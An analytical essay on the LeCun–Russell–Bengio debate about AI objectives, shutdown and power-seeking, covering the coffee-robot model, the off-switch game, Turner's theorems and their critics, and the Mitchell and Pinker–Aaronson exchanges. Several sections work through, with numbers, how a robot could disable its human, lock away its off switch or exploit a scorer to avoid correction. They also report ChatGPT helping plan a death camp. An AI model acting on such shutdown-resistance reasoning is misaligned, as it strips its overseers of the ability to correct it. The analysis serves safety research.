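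In spring 2020, Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares, after early tests suggested that the change reduced false content. Later that year, it told staff that it would cut the value of an "angry" reaction to zero. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the reshare fix to other content if it reduced engagement. A Facebook spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, which is a fair reason not to blame the formula for too much.

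The documents support Russell on how hard it is to choose a good objective. Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people to help set the weights, and the new measure still rewarded things it was not supposed to. LeCun was right that people could change the objective, and they did several times. But he had proposed a mechanism for changing objectives quickly, and the partial fix for reshares took about two years. The delay was partly due to the interests of the people in charge, as Bengio might have predicted. The ranking program did nothing to prevent anyone from changing it, so the case is no evidence for the subgoals in Russell's coffee example.

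### Corporations, climate change and designed threats

LeCun agreed that good objectives are hard to design and that there would be mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings and cars without seat belts. But he wrote that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such," and disputed that there was a high risk of building something catastrophic by accident.

Russell answered with the example of climate change, which many people consider an existential or near-existential threat, though nobody designed it to be one. People created the corporation, which maximises a fixed objective, and fossil-fuel corporations became very powerful and "in certain relevant senses, super-intelligent". He claimed that they had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier and had outwitted the rest of humanity. He had just attended a National Academy of Sciences meeting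 where, he said, the consensus was that developing ways to manage sunlight to cool the planet was too dangerous. Attendees feared that fossil-fuel companies would use the technology as leverage to keep burning carbon.

If climate change is an existential threat, it refutes LeCun's claim as he worded it. LeCun had also contradicted the claim a few comments earlier, when he wrote that attempts to correct corporations and governments sometimes fail, and that this was "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI". Presumably nobody designs those failures either. But the climate example is less useful as evidence about machines, because corporations consist of people with human ambitions, and they sell fuel to customers who want it.

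Russell compared his concern to what economists call externalities, costs that fall on people outside a transaction. He described them as the things left out of an objective function that get damaged when a system optimises it. Governments can measure carbon and tax it, unless the polluter is too powerful, but it is much harder to measure how far a program has manipulated what people want and believe. He therefore advised against using reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because the system will learn to manipulate them to get its reward. He wanted machines to be uncertain about their objectives and to leave alone any part of the world whose value to people is unclear.

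LeCun thought machines would be much easier to govern than corporations or people. Laws and education can influence people only through rewards and punishments, whereas engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. He wanted part of an autonomous AI system's objective to be trainable, so that its handlers could teach it to behave without reprogramming it. Bengio agreed that people have more control over machines, and he hoped that values learned through training might cope with unforeseen situations better than hard rules. But he could not rule out that AI systems would one day surpass people in ways that could "foil our attempts at setting objective functions".

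### Using one AI to set another's objective

LeCun replied that if people can build AI systems that powerful, they can also build similarly powerful ones to set the objectives, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs". In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network called the generator makes fake pictures, and another called the discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. Each gets better by competing with the other. The discriminator supplies the generator's objective, so no person has to define what makes a picture look real.

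Bengio, whose group introduced GANs in 2014, objected that discriminators tend to be biased. If engineers freeze the discriminator and keep training the generator against it, the generator ends up repeating one kind of output unless the training also rewards variety. For example, it might produce only a single cat picture that the discriminator rates very highly.

He made the same point about actor-critic learning, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward to expect. Suppose the critic predicts 7 points, and the actor tries two actions that earn 9 and 5. Training encourages the action that beat the prediction by 2 and discourages the one that fell 2 short. If the critic had wrongly predicted 10, the differences would be −1 and −5, but the first action would still be 4 points ahead. The critic's error does little harm because which action ranks higher depends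 on the real rewards. If engineers used the critic's prediction as the objective instead, the actor would learn to seek out situations that the critic overrates.

An AI that scores another AI's plans for their effect on people would face the same difficulty, since a good planner will tend to find plans that the scorer overrates. LeCun could answer that engineers should keep training the scorer, as they do the discriminator in a GAN. But the discriminator learns from real photographs, and the scorer would need equally reliable examples of good behaviour, including in situations nobody has encountered yet. Bengio said that he was not afraid of research challenges, and that he liked Russell's idea of a machine that stays on a conservative course when it is unsure whether an action might hurt someone.

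### Where they agreed

LeCun also thought the discussion was premature. Until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous AI of any real intelligence, he wrote, they were arguing about the sex of angels. Russell called this a very weak argument. He said Omohundro's objection applies to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, so people can see that making a future system more capable would be a problem without knowing how it will work. LeCun replied that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance, he said, and the systems then carried out the task without regard to the objective. He added that machines that could devise new strategies existed in games and simple simulations, but learned too inefficiently to be practical in the real world.

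This was a fair description of most AI in 2019, and it explains why nobody had to worry about a photo-labelling program resisting shutdown. But such systems could still do harm, as Russell's examples had shown. Bengio agreed with LeCun that machines that might resist shutdown were still far off, but he also agreed with Russell that it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues".

Towards the end of the exchange, LeCun listed what he thought they might agree on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be updatable, and people must update them whenever bad effects emerge. It should also be easy to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, as parents educate children. Bengio agreed but worried about the growing power of companies, governments and perhaps future AI systems. He said that when people were weak,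 their mistakes were limited and local. Smarter agents can cheat more easily and do more damage, which leaves less time to notice and correct a bad objective. LeCun would have people change the objective once they saw the harm, while Russell wanted the machine to hold back beforehand because it does not know exactly what people want.

LeCun thought the remaining disagreement was perhaps about the risk of accidentally building powerful systems with "badly-designed and (somehow) un-modifiable objectives". His "somehow" suggests that he saw an unmodifiable objective as a strange engineering fault. But Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that a machine may have reason to protect its current objective even if its designers meant to keep it modifiable. Bengio came close to this argument when he wrote about systems that could foil our attempts, but nobody in the thread put it to LeCun.

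## Does the coffee robot example prove what Russell said?

In the Facebook thread, Russell said it was trivial to construct a toy model in which a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee disables the human who might switch it off. That is true. He made a broader claim in the *Vanity Fair* passage that LeCun pasted into the thread, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. There he said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, and that "any risk to the coffee has to be countered". Whether that holds depends on the drawbacks of countering a risk, which the example leaves out.

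### The example with numbers

Suppose delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot and nothing else is worth anything. If the robot goes straight for the coffee, there is a probability p = 0.05 that the human switches it off before it delivers, so the expected value is 1 − p, or 0.95. If it first presses a button that disables the human, it is certain to deliver, and the expected value is 1. Pressing the button is therefore better by p, even if p is one in a million, so Russell's phrase "however small" is correct in this version.

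Now suppose the robot is slightly impatient. Let g be its discount factor, the number written γ in the formula for a Markov decision process, so that a reward one step later is worth g times as much. If pressing the button takes one extra step, the two plans compare like this:

disable the human first: g

go straight for the coffee: 1 − p

The steps that both plans share cancel out, so the robot should press the button only if g is greater than 1 − p. With p = 0.05, a robot with g = 0.97 presses it and a robot with g = 0.94 doesn't. For any g below 1, some risks are too small to justify pressing it. At g = 0.97, the robot ignores any p under 3 per cent. Similarly, if pressing uses battery worth c, the robot presses only when p is greater than c.

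"However small" holds only when delay and action carry no penalty. Russell was entitled to pick a model without such penalties, because he had claimed only that one could be constructed. But that model can't support the statement that a machine must counter every risk, however small, because it shows only what can happen.

Impatience provides little safety, though, because longer tasks give the human more chances to intervene. If the human has a 1 per cent chance of switching the robot off at each step and the trip takes 20 steps, p is about 18 per cent, and the robot with g = 0.97 has a clear reason to press the button.

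### Retaliation, penalties and standing orders

Zador objected that people might retaliate. Let q be the probability that somebody stops the robot before it delivers the coffee because it disabled the human. Without discounting, disabling the human is then worth 1 − q, which is worse than leaving the human alone whenever q is greater than p, the probability that the human switches the robot off. If p is 0.05 and q is 0.10, the robot gets 0.90 by disabling the human and 0.95 by leaving the human alone. The objection is a good answer for a household robot whose owner rarely uses the off switch.

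Fear of retaliation restrains the robot best when nobody plans to switch it off. If the owner has noticed a fault and is walking towards the switch, p might be 0.9, and the robot would do better to attack even with q at 0.5, because its expected payoff would be 0.5 instead of 0.1. The robot's method also matters, because disabling the human or the switch quietly provokes less retaliation than doing it violently.

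LeCun's safeguard term is a penalty K for disabling the human. Disabling the human is then worth 1 − K, so any K above p prevents it. Since p is 0.05, a penalty of 0.06 would be enough, and LeCun could set it at 100 to be safe. But the penalty doesn't apply if the robot instead locks the kitchen door so that nobody can reach its switch, and that plan still has an expected value of 1.

| Plan | Expected value |
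|---|---|
| Go straight for the coffee | 0.95 |
| Disable the human, with no costs | 1.00 |
| Disable the human, one step's delay, g = 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Disable the human, 10 per cent risk of retaliation | 0.90 |
| Disable the human, penalty of 100 | −99.00 |
| Lock the kitchen door, penalty of 100 still in force | 1.00 |

A designer could respond by rewarding the robot for a shutdown, so that being switched off makes no difference to its total reward. If a shutdown also gives a reward of 1, going straight is worth 0.95 + 0.05 = 1, the same as disabling the human. Nate Soares and colleagues explored this kind of approach in 2015. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports their finding that at best it makes a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. A coffee robot that gets a reward of 1 for switching itself off has no particular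 reason to make coffee.

LeCun had also pointed out that the robot's motive to stay on disappears once it delivers the coffee. That is right for a single cup. But suppose the order is for one cup a day for 100 days, with a 5 per cent chance each day that the human switches the robot off for good before the cup arrives. A robot that leaves the human alone will deliver about 19 cups on average, while one that disables the human will deliver 100, or 99 if doing so takes up the whole first day.

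### Russell's remedy: the off-switch game

Russell co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, which appeared three years before the Facebook thread. One of the views it examines is that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. It cites a 2015 interview with "Facebook's artificial intelligence expert", presumably LeCun, for this view.

In the coffee model, the human is just an interruption that the robot learns nothing from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed this by giving the robot the goal of doing what is best for the human, without telling it exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A shutdown has a payoff of 0.

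Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Its options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a well-informed human: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is better by 4 because the human blocks the plan exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. If the human instead pressed the switch at random one time in five, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch and act, which would be worth 4.

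The game answers the coffee example by describing a machine that has a reason to let people correct its objective. This ought to have appealed to LeCun, who wanted people to be able to do so. But the result depends on several assumptions.

One condition is that the human judges well. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only when e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a very young child. A responsible designer would not put an off switch within the child's reach.

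The robot also has to stay uncertain. If it studies the human and lowers the chance of harm from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should wait only if the human makes mistakes less than about 2 per cent of the time. A robot that is completely certain will defer only to a perfectly rational human. This is harmless if the robot has learned the right thing, but if it has become confident about something false, it will resist the correction it needs.

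Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies is less useful to the human, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also assumed a single decision in which the human's response is the only source of information. They noted that if the robot could learn about the human's preferences some other way, it might disable the switch, learn about them, and then decide for itself. Their model also assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the payoff. In the example above, the robot would stop waiting if the delay reduced the payoff by more than 4.

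The game starts with a robot that already aims to benefit the human. It doesn't cover how to build such a robot, which was a large part of what Russell and LeCun disagreed about.

Later researchers relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of belief and human error, and criticises the original for assuming bell-shaped beliefs and one convenient formula for mistakes. In this more general version, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled a human with limited reasoning who signals her preferences to the machine. They again found that a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to many steps, and at each step an AI either acts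 alone or asks. The AI's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, not from built-in doubt about what the human wants.

### Turner's theorems

The coffee robot is only one model. Alex Turner spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, and later wrote that he wished he had been months further along when the thread appeared. In his review of the exchange, he said he would never use it to introduce anyone to the subject. But he thought Zador and LeCun had raised at least one good question in their essay: if people choose a machine's objective, why must they choose one that rewards seeking power?

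Turner gave his own answer in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), first released in December 2019 and presented in revised form at a major machine-learning conference in 2021. The paper cited the essay, the Facebook thread and Pinker's podcast with Russell as examples of people attributing such fears to anthropomorphism. Turner and his colleagues tried to settle the matter with mathematics that makes no reference to human psychology.

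They kept the environment fixed and varied the rewards. Suppose a robot can end up permanently in room A, in room B, or switched off, and these three outcomes are scored 3, 2 and 1 in every possible order. Being switched off scores highest in two of the six orders. In the other four, the best plan is to avoid shutdown. If there are 99 rooms, being switched off scores highest in only 1 per cent of the orders.

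The theorem on shutdown generalises this count to all the ways of rearranging any reward function's rewards among the states. If the agent could settle permanently somewhere other than the shutdown state, at least as many rearrangements favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up shut down. The paper uses "most" only in this sense, though the share can be much larger, as with the 99 rooms. Turner and colleagues illustrated the result with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the maze and ghosts but replacing the score with arbitrary rewards. For most of these rewards, the best strategy still avoids dying straight away, because a living player can reach thousands of outcomes, while death leads only to the "game over" screen.

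"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If every state gets a random score between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can choose between two places to settle has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Seeking power is not always optimal under this definition. In one of the paper's examples, the option with more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn rewards, because for the rest it is a detour.

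The proofs require a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions). The shutdown result applies to agents that care only about their long-run average reward. This fits the coffee example, where the robot also had to be completely patient before it would counter every risk. Turner and colleagues had another result that holds at any discount rate, but it requires the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, a condition they acknowledged is hard to satisfy.

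The biggest gap between the theorems and real machines is that the theorems require optimal policies. An optimal policy uses every opportunity that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. By that standard, as Turner and colleagues pointed out, you have the power to win the lottery, because some policy has you choose the winning ticket. A trained system can act only on what it learned in training. If engineers trained a coffee robot in kitchens where it never found the button, it might fetch coffee very well without ever learning to disable anyone, even though the optimal policy would do so.

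Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They expected their main conclusions to carry over to less perfect agents but did not prove it. They also only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

Turner later added a more basic reservation in a note to his review of the thread. The review had treated reward functions as if they specified a system's goals, which he now considered a serious misconception. He thought that reward, in many cases, works more like a setting for how strongly each training example changes the system. If so, rewarding a robot for fetching coffee does not necessarily produce a robot that wants coffee, let alone one that wants the reward. A theorem about which plans earn the most reward is then a poor guide to what the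 trained robot will try to do. This also weakens Russell's example as a forecast, because his robot simply has the goal its designers wrote down.

### Gallow and Thorstad: from useful to likely

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepted for the sake of argument that a superintelligent machine would have desires that nobody could predict. He asked what it would probably do if those desires were drawn at random. He objected to assuming that a machine will pursue whatever would be useful to it. He wrote that being a billionaire would help him with most of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take.

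He also described a machine much like the coffee robot, with the single goal of bringing you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this machine to stop and gather resources or improve its own mind, because you would have to wait longer for the milk. The discount factor also matters here, because a machine that gives less weight to later results has a reason to skip preparations that it would otherwise make.

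Gallow proved that in any one-off choice between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. The apparent conflict with Russell, whose robot always prefers to press the button, comes from what each allows the machine to care about. Gallow's machine can care about everything that happens, including how it got the coffee, so for every set of desires that favours pressing the button, another counts against it. Russell's robot cares only about the coffee, so it values pressing the button only as a means of getting it.

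Which model is more realistic depends on how training shapes a system's goals. Engineers do not pick a system's desires at random, and a system trained to do one job might well end up caring about little else, in which case Russell's calculation would be the better guide. But if training also makes the system care somewhat about how it does the job, his example leaves out something important.

Gallow found that a machine with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and give it more choices later. The bias towards keeping its desires supports one of Bostrom's predictions, and the bias towards more choices is close to Turner's result. But Gallow found no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. He pointed out that a novel and disruptive machine might leave less to chance by destroying itself than by protecting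 itself. He concluded that these biases only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

David Thorstad criticized the theorems more directly. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raised five challenges to them, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) concentrated on three. He argued that an agent may find power useful and still not pursue it, and that it may pursue some power without wanting permanent control over humanity. For example, he could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe works only if machines would seek power at any cost to people. He thought Turner's shutdown result mostly addressed a different question, whether a machine that already wanted to disempower humanity would let people stop it.

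One of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state of the robot with rooms A and B with 98 harmless states, in which it counts sheep in different ways and can never leave. A sheep-counting state now comes top in 98 per cent of the possible orders of the 100 outcomes, so by Turner's method of counting, most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. If this is right, designers have an easy way to make machines harmless. But a sensible machine might treat 98 kinds of sheep-counting much like one shutdown, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what a machine will do. Thorstad had some sympathy with the second answer.

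The Dreamland objection weakens the counting argument but does not affect Russell's coffee robot example. Counting sheep in Dreamland does not produce coffee, so a robot that wants coffee will stay out for the same reason it avoids being switched off. The objection fails here because Russell's example assumes one particular goal, but for the same reason the example cannot show how common such goals are.

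Thorstad also denied that we can learn what a machine will value by counting the possible rearrangements of its values. As an example, he said that he would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he is law-abiding by luck. Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this in a footnote, writing that some reward functions may be more likely than others in practice. They still thought it might be hard to specify a reward that didn't encourage the wrong behaviour.

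Thorstad wanted to show that modern systems are not like Russell's single-minded machines, so he told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, an example from Russell's book. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such a system understands more than the literal wording of an instruction, but weak evidence about what it would do in the middle of a long task, because describing the right action in a conversation is much easier than choosing it when it conflicts with a goal.

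*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Turner's and his critics'. It defends the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that this often fails to predict behaviour, because in many situations none of the agent's options clearly offers more power than the others. The idea predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. The coffee model suggests one reason, which is that a robot that powerful could disable the human with almost no effort and almost no risk of retaliation. Under those conditions, Russell's "however small" is nearly true.

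## 2019–2022: Arguments over what intelligence includes

Russell's coffee robot plans brilliantly, but its only goal is coffee. A few weeks after the Facebook exchange, Melanie Mitchell argued that such a machine makes little sense, because general intelligence comes with common sense and values. Her argument shifted the dispute from what goals machines might have to what "intelligence" includes. Pinker and Aaronson discussed that question in 2022, though Pinker's view of intelligence was almost the reverse of Mitchell's.

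### Mitchell's common-sense argument

In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, a New York Times article, Mitchell (2019) replied to an opinion piece by Russell and to his book *Human Compatible*. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate-control system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell thought the example combined qualities that do not go together. She quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which includes "general wisdom and social skills" far beyond any person's, yet Russell's machine lacks the common sense to see that nobody wanted carbon dioxide removed by eliminating humanity.

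Mitchell thought people imagine superintelligent machines by taking general human ability, adding a computer's speed and precision, and leaving out emotions, biases and the need for sleep. She argued that many of these supposed defects may be part of what makes people generally intelligent, since human intelligence evolved largely to let us live in groups. She expected a generally intelligent machine to develop its objectives as people do, by living in human society, instead of having engineers "insert" them. Common sense and social judgement would then temper what it tried to do. She thought such a machine was many decades, if not centuries, away, and admitted that she could not prove her view of general intelligence.

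Mitchell also borrowed an argument from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". People can't use the elaborate calculations their neurons perform to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking computer might likewise have no access to the fast circuits it runs on. This is a good reason not to picture a machine mind as a human mind with arithmetic built in. But it only weakly supports expecting human limitations, because a thinking computer could send its sums to an ordinary program, just as people who add slowly use calculators.

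Mitchell's prediction that a machine would pick up its objectives from its surroundings is less reassuring than she made it sound. Russell, like Mitchell, doubted that engineers could work out the right values in advance and build them into a machine. Designers might have even less control over objectives learned from the surroundings, and the same society produces both honest and dishonest people. Mitchell's conclusion therefore depends on her further claim that general intelligence cannot exist without values and social judgement.

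### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* adapted a chapter of his book into a general reply to sceptics. He also debated Mitchell in a podcast episode that his research centre at Berkeley announced in February 2021 (CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021)). He defended the motion and she opposed it (Munk Debates' *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*). Russell used the story of King Midas and said that AI needed a new foundation, according to the Computing Community Consortium, a body of computing researchers on whose council Mitchell sat.

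A listener's account, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, describes a long argument about the word "intelligence". Mitchell said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by an incomplete instruction. She thought it would be a mistake to call a machine superhuman if it burned up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task it was given, since it would lack common sense that even humans have. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue either beneficial or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to write down what people mean by "good" in one objective function.

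Mitchell was talking about whether the machine knows what people want, and Russell about whether it has any reason to act on that knowledge. Pinker had run the two together in 2018, when he argued that a clever machine would not misread its instructions. The climate machine could understand people's wishes perfectly well and still ignore them. Suppose it chooses between plans by this score:

score = −(excess carbon dioxide, in parts per million) + w × (percentage of people who would approve)

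A gradual clean-up leaves an excess of 20 parts per million and has 90 per cent approval, so it scores −20 + 90w, where w is the weight the machine gives to approval. Killing everyone eventually leaves no excess and has no approval, so it scores 0. If w is zero, the machine kills everyone, even though it has correctly predicted their opinion. If w is above about 0.22, it chooses the clean-up. More common sense makes the predicted percentages more accurate but does not change w, which is set by the designers or by training.

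The same score shows why Mitchell's point still matters. If w is 1 and the machine has so little common sense that it thinks 95 per cent of people would approve of the drastic plan, that plan scores 95 and the clean-up 70. A machine built to please people is therefore also dangerous if it doesn't understand them. If it does understand them, its designers can base its objective on that understanding. Russell's own remedy needs such a machine, because a robot meant to do what people want must be able to find out what that is.

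One reader of the listener's account thought a capable AI could probably distinguish what people say from what they mean. But he saw no guarantee that it would use this skill to repair its own basic goals, since people sometimes discover that their parents wanted them to have different desires and keep their own anyway.

The listener thought Mitchell and Russell did not really disagree about machines. In this reading, Russell used "intelligent" to mean able to steer the future towards many different goals, and Mitchell used it to mean something closer to friendly or helpful. Dropping the word and asking whether a machine might have the first quality without the second would have made the debate clearer. They would still have disagreed, because Mitchell had argued in 2019 that the first quality cannot develop without common sense and values, which is a claim about how minds work and could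 be false.

Some evidence against Mitchell's view came in March 2023, when the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel published *ChatGPT to happily designs a death camp, remote work, how puppies learn*. Hoel (2023) reported that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had helped him plan a death camp on his first attempt, and had suggested mass graves as the most efficient way to dispose of the bodies. The program understood the request, and no social judgement stopped it from helping. Mitchell could fairly answer that ChatGPT was not generally intelligent in her sense. Hoel had also supplied the murderous aim himself, as a test.

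### Pinker and Aaronson on the sped-up Einstein

In the Towards Data Science interview *Existential risk from AI*, Mitchell said that AI had excelled in fairly narrow fields such as speech recognition and translation, and that the challenge was to get a machine to adapt what it has learned from one task to another. By 2022, researchers were arguing about whether GPT-3 was a step in that direction. OpenAI had trained this language model only to continue text, but it could attempt many kinds of writing. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes an essay by Pinker on whether larger versions would lead to general intelligence, Aaronson's response, and Pinker's reply.

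Pinker thought the question was badly posed because "general intelligence" is meaningless as a description of a mechanism. He proposed defining intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. The computer scientist John McCarthy had defined it in almost the same words decades earlier, according to a tweet in New Savanna's *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022). Under Pinker's definition, whether a basketball strategy is intelligent depends on whether you are trying to win or lose, and on whether you are playing by professional or college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He asked who would care whether the best program for driving a car was also a good babysitter, and he expected "better and better gadgets" and no superintelligence.

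Pinker held that a designer has to build a goal into a system from outside, whereas Mitchell had said that nobody could easily insert objectives into a general intelligence. Each of these reasons for not worrying weakens the other. If Pinker is right, a machine can be extremely competent and still have a terrible goal, as Russell said. But engineers cannot simply install a harmless goal, which is what Pinker expected them to do, if Mitchell is right.

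The basketball example shows that nobody can measure intelligence without specifying a task, but it doesn't rule out a system that is good at a very wide range of tasks. Pinker also wrote that no logician had set out a normative model of general intelligence, and a commenter, John Lawrence Aspden, offered AIXI as a candidate. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It is the kind of model Pinker said was missing, but no computer can run it. Aspden admitted this but said he would be stunned if usable approximations did not exist.

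Aaronson had no definition to offer, so he gave an example. If thinking is a form of computation, a computer could in principle simulate Albert Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, and then run the simulation a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, the program would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. (The real Einstein took about a year and then ten more, or roughly nine hours and four days at that speed.) Aaronson added sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, and asked whether they would not soon be the dominant intellectual force on earth. He thought almost anyone would call these programs superintelligent. He left the question of whether people could build anything like them to engineers, and did not claim to know the answer.

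Pinker replied that AI was not heading that way, since nobody was reconstructing Einstein's brain. He added that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, for example, Einstein said that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself, and Pinker doubted that anyone would be impressed by a machine that produced such advice in seconds. But Aaronson's programs would not need to be wise about everything. As the commenter Joshua Zelinsky noted, a machine that can't write novels or judge political situations could still do enormous damage.

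Pinker's stronger objections concerned search and experiment. He argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster would hardly help. Suppose each theory is a string of n binary digits, which gives 2ⁿ candidates. Since a thousand is about 2¹⁰, a program that could check every 40-digit theory could, at a thousand times the speed, check every 50-digit theory in the same time. If the true theory takes 200 digits, the extra speed is almost useless. Pinker said success depends on being able to look in the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be.

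In the first comment under the post, Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". He had started with a simulation of Einstein, which he assumed was as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and then made it faster. He chose this example to avoid assuming any talent that might be impossible. The rejoinder succeeds because Pinker's arithmetic applies to a program that tries theories one after another, which Einstein did not do.

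The thought experiment of a sped-up Einstein leaves open how much he would discover after his first great papers. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, imagined speeding up a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atoms. He expected this physicist to produce thousands of mediocre papers, and thought nobody could be confident how much more Einstein would have achieved with extra time. Aaronson had allowed that a thousand years might not have helped Einstein much, but considered this a radical view that needed an argument.

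Pinker argued that scientists who think a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster, because faster thinking does not speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials. This objection applies however capable the program is. If half of a research project is thinking and half is waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking only doubles the speed. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the gain is at most tenfold.

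This limit is tighter in some fields than in others. Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, argued that the theoretical basis for special relativity existed by 1862, so a superintelligence could have found it 43 years early without any new measurements. He chose a favourable case with the benefit of hindsight, and developing a new drug would be a much less favourable one. Still, machines could pull far ahead of people without a thousandfold gain, because a group that did ten years' research every year would soon have technology its rivals lacked.

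The sped-up Einstein is an odd example for a debate about anthropomorphism. A neuron-by-neuron copy of a man would inherit his drives, including any appetite for status that evolution gave him, so LeCun's argument that machines have no evolutionary ancestry would not apply to it. Aaronson did not expect real AI to come from copying brains. He used the example only to show that superintelligence is possible, and it did not help predict what a superintelligence would want.

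### The alpha male again

In his reply to Aaronson, Pinker repeated his 2014 complaint that many people base their idea of a machine's wants on human males. He argued that treating intelligence as "a kind of wonder stuff" leads people to imagine an intelligent tool developing "an alpha-male lust for domination" and to worry about a machine with some absurdly general goal, such as curing cancer. He preferred to prepare for mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people by their data and deliberate deception, with different remedies for each, as people do for fires and drownings.

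In his second comment under the post, Aaronson wrote that an AI with no lust for domination would still be dangerous if its vision of the world differed from ours and it had the power to carry it out. People have driven at least 900 animal species extinct, usually because the animals were in the way or nobody cared enough to protect them, not from any wish to dominate them. The extinctions establish his narrow point that destruction does not require a wish to dominate. He did not argue that cleverer creatures always destroy others, which would have invited Pinker's old reply about jet planes and eagles.

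He did not explain there why a machine with a harmless goal would seek power. Aspden did, with the example of a selfless altruist who doesn't care about being dictator of the world but would find it much easier to end world poverty as one. In the discussion thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, readers unfairly guessed that Pinker might never have come across instrumental convergence. He had described the argument about survival to Russell two years earlier and rejected it, though his remark about the alpha male did not answer it.

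Aaronson also asked how anyone could be sure that no organisation would ever release an AI with an open-ended goal. He supposed that Pinker was right and all AIs kept to narrow tasks, such as proving one theorem or writing one popular book, but did each better than any person. People would end up living in something like a giant preschool or retirement home run by AI, without any machine having forced them into it. He preferred this to annihilation, but thought that machines having so much control was reason enough to start working out how to keep them to something like Asimov's laws. The scenario avoids most of Pinker's objections because it requires neither a dominance drive nor a general-purpose mind. It does require people to keep handing over tasks, which they could decide not to do.

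### IQ scores and Superman

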